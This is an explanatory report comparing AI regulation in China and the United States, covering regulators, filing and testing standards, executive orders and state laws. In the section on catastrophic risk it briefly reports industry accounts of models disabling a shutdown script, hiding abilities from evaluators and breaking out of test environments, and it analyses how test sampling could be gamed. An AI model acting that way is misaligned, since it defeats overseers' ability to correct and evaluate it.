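# AI regulation in China and the United States: rules, workers and who benefits

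## The two systems and what it means to serve an interest

China and the United States build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models but regulate them differently. A Chinese company must have a regulator accept its security assessment before it opens a generative AI service to the public. In the United States, federal officials test models only if the developer agrees, though a few states have passed binding laws. Critics suspect that the Chinese system mostly serves the ruling party and that the American system mostly serves shareholders. Checking either suspicion requires some background on who holds power in each country, how much force its legal documents have, and what counts as serving someone's interest.

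### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Because that threshold changes as the technology improves, laws often use a measurable stand-in, such as the amount of computing used in training or the developer's yearly revenue. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Many of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access.

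Both governments treat these models as strategic, partly because one system can be used for so many purposes. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society's mid-2026 briefing on talks between the two governments, lists uses ranging from cyber operations and the design of biological agents to scientific discovery and economic growth. The other reason is rivalry. In an executive order of December 2025, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), President Trump invoked a "race" for "supremacy" and concluded that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

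According to Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, China's leaders spent 2020 to 2022 cracking down on technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared, they were alarmed at how far China was behind the United States and reconsidered the balance between controlling the companies and encouraging them. So each state has its own stake in the industry's success, which makes it harder to tell a rule that favours the state from one that favours the companies.

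### Who holds power in China

The Communist Party stands above the government. Top leaders chair Party commissions that set direction and give approval, and the ministries and agencies below them write nearly all the AI regulations. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the two main development plans, one in 2017 and one in 2025 called "AI+", which aims to spread AI through the economy. The National People's Congress, the legislature, and its smaller Standing Committee both pass statutes.

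AI companies deal most with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of public-facing services. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission now chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, as the Asia Society notes. These ties fit Sheehan's finding that the CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI mainly to stop AI from disrupting existing controls on online content. In roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested that the agency's leading role might weaken once regulation moved beyond content. The CAC has kept that role so far, though more agencies are now involved.

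The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is one of the main agencies working alongside the CAC. The leadership gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries but never announced this, and outsiders do not know how well the coordination works. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, while the Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on research strategy and funds large projects. The police ministry handles law enforcement.

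Sheehan warns that turf wars inside this system are very hard to follow from abroad, and that parts of his own account are informed speculation. Cheng and Lim also dispute the usual picture of a comprehensive top-down regime with little room for anyone else to act, in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025).

### Who holds power in the United States

The president directs the federal agencies, Congress passes federal statutes, fifty states pass their own, and courts decide which of these stand. Congress has enacted no comprehensive AI law, so the White House and the states are the most active. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (April 2026) reports that nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after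 Trump told them not to.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. The Asia Society considers CAISI the government's largest pool of expertise in this work, but CAISI issues no licences and cannot hold back a release. It is also subject to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports while agencies carried out a new executive order on voluntary, classified testing.

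Other parts of government have stronger powers or longer experience of working in secret. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which are binding on companies. The National Security Agency, which both attacks and defends computer networks, wants a large say in how the government assesses frontier models. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Asia Society sees the same weakness in Beijing and Washington, where the officials who know how to test a model tend not to be the ones with authority over it.

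### What each kind of document can do

News reports use "AI rules" for documents of very different force. The main ones rank as follows.

| Document | Who issues it | Force | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the constitution ranks higher | The National People's Congress; the Standing Committee for its own laws |
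| Chinese administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; must not contravene statutes | State Council; Standing Committee if it conflicts with higher law |
| Chinese departmental measure | CAC or a ministry, often jointly | Binding; needs a basis in a higher document | The issuing departments; State Council |
| Chinese technical standard | Standards authorities | Binding if mandatory, voluntary if recommended | Standards authorities, on review |
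| State Council opinion | State Council | Directs ministries and local governments | State Council |
| US federal statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Binding nationwide; can displace state law | Congress; courts, if unconstitutional |
| US executive order | President | Directs federal agencies; needs a constitutional or statutory basis | Any later president; courts; Congress, where it delegated the power |
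| US state law | State legislature, normally with the governor's signature | Binding in that state | The state; Congress, through pre-emption; courts |

Most Chinese AI regulation consists of departmental measures. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a system that grew one technology at a time, through measures from the CAC and other authorities. Chinese scholars have drafted general AI laws, but the drafts have no legal effect. The *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), published in English by China Daily, limits what departmental measures can do. Under article 91, a department may implement laws and the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. Without a basis in one of these, it may not add to anyone's obligations or to its own powers. Under article 92, departments with overlapping remits must issue a rule together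 or ask the State Council for a regulation. This helps explain why, as the University of Turku comparison records, seven departments jointly wrote the measures on generative AI.

The Library of Congress (2014) warned researchers that they often cannot tell a Chinese administrative regulation from a departmental rule by its title. The signature is more reliable, since the premier signs the order for a regulation and the head of the department signs the order for a rule.

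A company that thinks a measure oversteps article 91 has few ways to challenge it. Chinese courts cannot directly review departmental rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *China’s Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* (2019). They can examine lesser official documents, but only in a lawsuit over a government action that relied on one. The State Council can alter or annul a departmental measure, so the check on the regulator comes mostly from higher in the government.

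The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017, translated by AppInChina) bans the sale of products and services that fail a mandatory technical standard, but only encourages the use of recommended standards. China's 2025 safety standard for generative AI services is a recommended one. But its drafters meant it to support filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants the CAC to accept its filing has good reason to follow it. In its translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

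A State Council opinion has more political than legal weight. Ministries and local governments are expected to act on it through plans, budgets and rules. But it is not an administrative regulation, and article 91 does not name opinions among the documents on which a department may base new obligations. An opinion affects companies mostly through the officials who carry it out.

In the United States, an executive order has legal effect only where the president draws on a power from the Constitution or from Congress, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a report for Congress. Courts can review whether he has done so. An order cannot pre-empt state law, which means displacing it with federal law. The law firm Steptoe describes three ways pre-emption can happen: Congress may write into a statute that it overrides state law, courts may infer that federal regulation has filled the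 whole field, or a state law may conflict with a federal one so directly that nobody could obey both. All three require federal law. Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) therefore argued, within days of the December 2025 order against state AI regulation, that the order could not cancel any state statute. The order could still direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws and make legislators nervous about passing more.

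### Four groups and their interests

A rule serves a group's interest if the group ends up better off than it would have been without the rule. Four groups matter most for AI.

Shareholders own the companies that build or use AI, and profit is the clearest sign that they are gaining. The state means the governing leadership and its agencies. It may want growth, tax revenue and military strength, but political control is the most distinctive sign of its interest, for instance whether chatbots keep to official positions. Workers include the people who use AI on the job and the people it replaces, and the signs to look for are wages and jobs. Users and the wider public gain when useful services are cheap or free and lose when those services harm them.

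The groups overlap, since an engineer may hold shares and a state may own part of a company. Their interests also conflict. A price cut that pleases users reduces profit, and software that saves an employer money may put somebody out of work. AI regulation itself offers workers the least of any group, at least in China. A Caixin Global commentary of August 2026 judged the country's tools better developed for misuse and technical failure than for lost jobs, and called for closer links with civil and labour law. Much of a Chinese worker's protection from replacement will therefore lie outside the CAC's rules.

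A rule's stated purpose, its effects and who benefits from it are also separate questions. In mid-2026 American officials used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model. They said the purpose was security, because foreign adversaries might "jailbreak" the model, meaning get round its safeguards. The order reached much further, since most foreign nationals are not adversaries. The Asia Society suggests that it may also have pushed companies and governments abroad towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington could not switch off in the same way. If so, the order brought customers to the United States' main competitor. This is conjecture, without figures on who switched, but it illustrates how a rule could benefit people its makers did not intend to help.

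### Evidence, and the trouble with comparing two countries

Legal texts, government plans and budgets are good evidence of what a rule is meant to do. Enforcement records and tests of how models answer political questions are evidence of its effects. Court rulings on dismissed workers, studies of jobs and wages, company accounts and prices come closer to showing who gains. Lobbying records and changes between drafts show which groups pushed for what, and so whom those groups expected a rule to help. Polls show what the public wants, but the rules may not deliver it.

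None of this fits neatly under the usual labels for the two countries. The University of Turku comparison starts with the legal scholar Anu Bradford's description of the United States as market-driven and China as state-led. It then cites Wenlong Li's objection that such types miss disagreements within each country and the gap between written rules and enforcement. The objection seems right, since the American system includes both a federal government that leaves developers alone and a state legislature that regulates them, and an average of the two would not describe either accurately.

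The main obstacle to drawing conclusions is that China and the United States differ in much besides their AI rules, including their political values and economies. Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies* (2026) describes a concentrated American industry and a more distributed Chinese one, which the central government coordinates more actively. If AI services turn out to be cheaper in China, the filing system might be one cause, but so might competition among many developers, open-weight releases, subsidies or lower wages. With only two countries to compare, there is no way to separate these causes.

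Comparisons within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries because the political system stays roughly constant. A researcher can compare the same companies before and after a rule takes effect, or similar workers in two American states when only one has passed a law. But each result covers one rule and one group, and combining many such results into a judgement on a whole system requires assumptions from outside the studies.

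## What Chinese rules require of AI companies

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must comply with three general statutes on networks and data, several sets of departmental measures and, in practice, a national safety standard with numerical pass marks. These texts are evidence of official priorities because the drafters had to decide what to require, what to measure and what only to recommend.

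### The layers of law

Three laws that predate today's chatbots apply to AI companies in China. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes companies responsible for the security of their networks and requires many of them to check users' identities. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires stricter protection for data that the state considers important. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, requires companies to have consent or another legal ground before they use personal information. It also lets people refuse a decision made by software alone if it affects them significantly.

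An amendment passed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the new language covers risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, and endorses using AI to defend networks. The clause sets out what the state should support and supervise, but gives AI companies no new duties. It may matter more to the CAC, which can now cite a statute that mentions AI when it needs a legal basis for new duties.

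The specific duties are mostly in the departmental measures below.

| Measures on | Date | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Services that rank, recommend or dispatch by algorithm | File influential algorithms with the CAC; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis | In force January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, voices or video | Verify users' identities; label content that could mislead; prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
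| Generative AI | In force August 2023 | Generative services open to the public in mainland China | Assess security and file; use lawful training data; stop and report illegal output |
| Labelling | In force September 2025 | Generative services and the platforms that carry their output | Attach visible and hidden labels |
| Ethics review | Issued April 2026 | Universities, research institutes and companies | Have an ethics committee review AI projects before they proceed |
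| AI companions | In force July 2026 | Services that offer continuous emotional interaction | Intervene when a user is at risk; protect minors |

The older measures stay in force when new ones take effect, so a chatbot that also makes pictures falls under at least three sets of measures. The 2022 measures also contain a duty towards delivery workers, who get their orders and routes from an algorithm.

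Most of these measures apply once a product reaches the public, but the ethics measures also cover the research that comes before. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the social enterprise Concordia AI, an institution may hire an outside centre for the ethics review. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts, and the same centre may not carry out both. How much this will restrain developers depends on technical standards that two government-affiliated institutes still have to write.

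### Taking one chatbot through filing

China's generative AI measures exempt research and in-house tools that the public cannot use. Article 17 applies to public services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC took this test from a 2018 rule on services such as forums, livestreams and chat groups. The test is vague, and in practice almost any general-purpose chatbot meets it.

The company must then assess its service. Zhang and colleagues summarise article 4 as requiring a provider to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and unfair business practices, respects individuals' rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an assessor.

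*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, gives the fullest public description of the report. It is a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It required the company to mark each provision as conforming, not conforming or not applicable, and to attach evidence. The company could submit a report with failures in it but had to explain them, for instance by proving that a different measure worked equally well or by giving a plan for complying later. The company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the assessment's legal part all had to sign. The 2025 national standard has no chapter on the report, which leaves the report's form to the CAC's own instructions.

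The company sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with documents such as its user agreement, blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the file and usually test the model themselves. They then pass the application to the national CAC, which decides whether to accept it and publishes the names of accepted services.

Article 17 is less strict than this procedure. It requires a security assessment and refers companies to the 2022 filing rules, which give them ten working days after launch to file an algorithm. For public chatbots, the CAC has created a separate filing that companies must complete before launch. The CAC's power to hold back a product therefore comes at least as much from administrative practice as from the published text.

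A company whose app directly calls another company's model only has to register with the provincial office if the CAC has already accepted that model. The national CAC does not review the model again. The app must show users which filed model it runs on. A company that substantially retrains the model generally cannot use this route. Registration saves small developers time and money, but it also gives them a reason to become customers of the companies whose models have been accepted. Developers cannot use this route for a foreign model that has never gone through filing.

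The duties continue after launch. Under the 2025 standard, the company must reassess the service after any important update and employ enough monitoring staff for its size. It must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material. Some provisions mainly protect users, such as a complaints channel and a way to opt out of training on their conversations. Users should be able to reach the opt-out within four clicks.

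### What the national standard tests

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside state institutes and universities. The Chinese word *anquan* in its title means both safety and security, and the drafters used it broadly. In the draft of a companion standard on training data, the term covered people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule, according to a note accompanying CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

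The 2025 standard lists 31 risks in five categories, and companies must prepare more thoroughly for some than for others. The figures below come from CSET's translation.

| Risk category | Risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk | Must the refusal test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 200 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
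| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | None | No |
| Violations of individuals' rights | 7 | 20 | None | No |
| Unreliability in sensitive uses, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | None | No |

The first category includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Most of the 31 risks concern harm to individuals, groups or businesses, so the list is not mainly about censorship. But the company must do the most work on the first category, which contains the political risks. The minimums for the question bank add up to 850 questions on the first two categories and 280 on the other three. The whole bank must have at least 2,000 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

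No risk on the list concerns people who lose their jobs to AI. Workers appear mainly as annotators, who label training data. The 2024 document required companies to allow annotators adequate and reasonable time for each task, but the 2025 standard omits this requirement.

The pass marks barely changed between the two versions.

| Check | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Reject if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
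| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items; 96% acceptable | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images; 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data; 98% acceptable | At least 10% of each type; 98% acceptable |
| Output, checked by people | At least 1,000 questions; 90% acceptable | Same |
| Output, checked by software | At least 1,000 questions by keyword and 1,000 by classifier; 90% acceptable in each | At least 1,000 questions by keyword, classifier or similar; 90% acceptable |
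| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 drawn from 500 or more; at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 drawn from 500 or more; at most 5% refused | Same |

The last check prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. The test questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may decline at most 15 out of 300. Its answers must still avoid all 31 risks, and the company must take steps to bring them closer to "mainstream perception".

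The 2025 standard also added checks for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that let an attacker control a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. It dropped the 2024 document's ban on training with information that Chinese law blocks, its review of the supply chain for chips and software, and its requirement to build only on filed foundation models. The 2024 document also required companies to act against a user after three illegal inputs in a row or five in a day. Companies now set and publish their own limits.

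### How much a pass proves

Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer to 91% of all the questions a tester might ask, and the tester draws 1,000 at random. At least 900 answers must be acceptable. If the questions are independent of each other, the number of acceptable answers, X, follows a binomial distribution:

- Expected value: 1,000 × 0.91 = 910
- Standard deviation: √(1,000 × 0.91 × 0.09) = √81.9 ≈ 9.05
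- Distance from the pass mark: (899.5 − 910) / 9.05 ≈ −1.16 standard deviations
- Probability of passing: P(X ≥ 900) ≈ 0.88

The calculation uses 899.5 because X is a whole number and its normal approximation is continuous. A model slightly better than the standard requires fails about one time in eight. By the same method, a model with a true rate of 89% passes about 17% of the time, one at exactly 90% slightly more than half the time, and one at 92% about 99% of the time. The test distinguishes a model at 88% from one at 92% very well, but between 89% and 91% chance strongly affects the result.

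The standard calls for a check by people and another by software. If people and software judged independent samples in the same way, the 91% model would pass both checks only about 77% of the time. But if a company drew its 1,000 questions without repeats from a bank of just 2,000, results would vary less because each sample would cover half the bank. A model that answers 91% of the bank acceptably would then pass a single check about 95% of the time.

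These chances matter less than who runs the test, which is usually the company. The standard sets a minimum sample but doesn't limit the number of attempts. A company whose model is at 89% could draw five samples for the human check and have about a 60% chance of passing at least once. The company also writes the question bank, so it could raise the score with easy questions without making the model safer. Officials' own questions are the main protection against both repeated sampling and easy questions.

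The pass mark is also an average, with no minimum for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 has 20 questions on harm to physical or mental health, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that gets all ten wrong loses one percentage point. The refusal test has a similar weakness. If one risk supplied 20 of the 500 questions, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would still have an expected refusal rate of about 96%.

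The 90% pass mark applies to a bank of questions about known risks. Most people ask about other things, so it does not mean that one in ten everyday answers will be harmful. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR)'s *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the Chinese original of the standard, also defines the tested content as the model's raw output. Filters on the finished service may catch some of what the model gets wrong, and the 90% figure does not measure how well they work.

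### Labels and companions

The labelling rules let people and platforms recognise AI-generated content. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory standard, sets out the technical details and separates explicit from implicit labels. An explicit label can be seen or heard, such as a line of text on an image. An implicit label is stored in the file's data and identifies the service that generated the content. When users upload files, platforms must check for implicit labels and warn viewers about content that is or may be synthetic.

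A provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. These records also help the authorities trace content back to a person, which is useful against fraud but would be equally useful against political satirists.

The companion measures apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, not to tutoring bots or productivity assistants. According to AI Safety in China, when a user appears to be in danger, for instance because of suicidal thoughts, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must create separate modes for different age groups and obtain a parent's consent for users under 14.

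The ban on virtual partners closes a market, so it was probably not meant to benefit shareholders, and it does little for political control. But the same measures encourage companion services for childcare and elderly care, so the CAC evidently wants the industry to grow in directions it approves of.

### Catastrophic risk is mostly a matter for advice

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or destruction, for example from a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. Chinese leaders take such risks seriously enough to plan for them. Zhang and colleagues note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They also conclude that the existing rules mainly address harmful content and security, and recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk. A company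 can currently complete the filing process without showing that its model can't help somebody make a biological weapon.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed official guidance. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development by improving itself, and that the pace and direction of change might escape human control. It also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It calls for work on international norms for catastrophic risks, and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

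None of this creates a legal duty. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier editions as non-binding, and the third comes from the same committee, which cannot make law. Its opening principles also make innovation the "first priority". Still, such advice can later turn into rules. Carnegie Endowment noted that the experts behind the 2025 edition came from regulators' technical bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, and suggested it might become a foundation for future policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law. The companion measures are a narrow exception.

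The binding rules have not kept pace with the warnings. TC260's 2024 document required companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits this passage. The 2024 document had no test for any of these dangers, which limits the loss, but a company preparing its filing now has even less reason to look for them.

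Officials also admit to gaps in existing testing. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state radio broadcaster CNR, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre said that routine professional testing urgently needed strengthening in several areas, including contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the guardrails meant to stop harmful output. The 2025 standard already requires companies to check for backdoors, so the problem there is probably a shortage of good tests rather than a lack of rules.

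It is less clear how worried the authorities are. AI Safety in China reported earlier that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. On 10 September 2026, the same newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reported that policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, which may explain why they have not made tests for these dangers compulsory.

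Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 version added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but Zhang and colleagues note that it has not published the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company kept its promise, or what it did if a model proved too capable in these areas.

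### The planned AI law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, China's planning agency, said that the country would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) points out that China still has no unified AI statute, and that in March the justice minister had promised only faster research on one. The new wording is stronger, but Wang gave no date and the government has not published a draft.

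His other remarks suggest what the planners want such a system to include. According to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (Zhou, 2026), Wang spoke of regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision with more room for error. He also wanted companies to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities, and regulators to recognise each other's findings and keep compliance costs down. On jobs, he promised to monitor displacement by AI more closely and adapt the social security system to new kinds of work. These would be tasks for the state, and he did not mention any duty on employers to keep or retrain the people they replace.

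Scholars disagree about whether China needs an AI law yet and what kind it should be. Two groups have proposed comprehensive statutes of around 30 pages. In April 2026 a third, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page draft "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. AI Safety in China reports that the draft would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance, give rights to people affected by AI and limit the state's own use of the technology. Limits on the state would be a real change, because the current measures mostly cover what companies must do. The same month, two articles in state media argued that it was too early for a systematic law and that one would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

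### What legal texts cannot show

It is hard to tell from the legal texts how officials use their discretion. Phrases such as "core socialist values" and "false and harmful information" could justify rejecting many answers or very few. The CAC does not publish the questions its officials ask a model or a list of the applications it rejected or sent back. Officials may give a company time to fix a failure to meet a written requirement, or keep one that meets every requirement waiting for months because an official disliked a single reply.

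The texts are also weak evidence of motive. The same ban on pornography or false information can protect the public and give the authorities a tool against critics. The number of clauses on a subject doesn't measure how much it matters in practice either, since officials may enforce a short rule strictly and ignore a long one.

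## What American rules require of AI companies

A company can release a chatbot to the American public without permission from any federal office. But a California statute requires the largest developers to publish safety documents by launch day. Federal officials will probably also ask to test those developers' models before release, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 after more than a year of trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

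### Federal policy before June 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed the first federal order aimed at frontier models, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It required the Commerce Department to make developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the developers' security measures and safety test results. Developers did not need approval to release models. The Biden administration also started the model testing that CAISI now does (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

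Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the testing body, which the Commerce Secretary re-established as CAISI that June. By May 2026, CAISI's taskforce on national security risks had members from more than ten agencies, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a notice from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the administration then tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that summer but dropped it. Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with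 "onerous" ones. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later directive lists six of their topics: children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. CSIS counts the pre-emption of "cumbersome" state laws as a seventh. The recommendations have no legal force, and Congress has not passed a law based on them.

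### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration changed its mind about testing because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help, and gave access only to selected organisations. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, then spoke of a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe."

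Officials drafted an order in May that allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

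Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence for new models.

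The order places the 30-day period before a model's release to the trusted partners, though many summaries describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait well over a month even if no one exceeds the 30 days.

Officials presented the detailed framework to companies on 4 August. The White House told Fortune (2026) that it had no plans to publish the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and excludes open models. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, because testing before release matters more for open models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one. The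 framework also leaves out the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish and Americans download.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. For export controls, the government has long published the technical thresholds that trigger a review while keeping its test methods secret. She argues that AI developers should likewise be able to predict whether officials will want to review a model, and should have a way to appeal.

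### Testing agreements and the September pledges

CAISI's agreements with developers predate the June order and are broader, covering biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. The developer gives CAISI a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards reduced so that testers can see what it can do without them. The agreements do not require anyone to fix the problems testers find. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were the last of the five developers to sign, in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

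In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a further set of promises, at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and to stop the models from hacking other systems, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no enforcement mechanism.

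The promises were given deadlines in December. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline without its auditor reporting anything.

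### Three state laws

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Carnegie Endowment observed that state bills in this period were moving away from liability and towards transparency.

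New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The original bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train AI models. The amendments, adopted in 2026, replaced that test with California's and copied much of that state's wording.

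| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Developers with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same |
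| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

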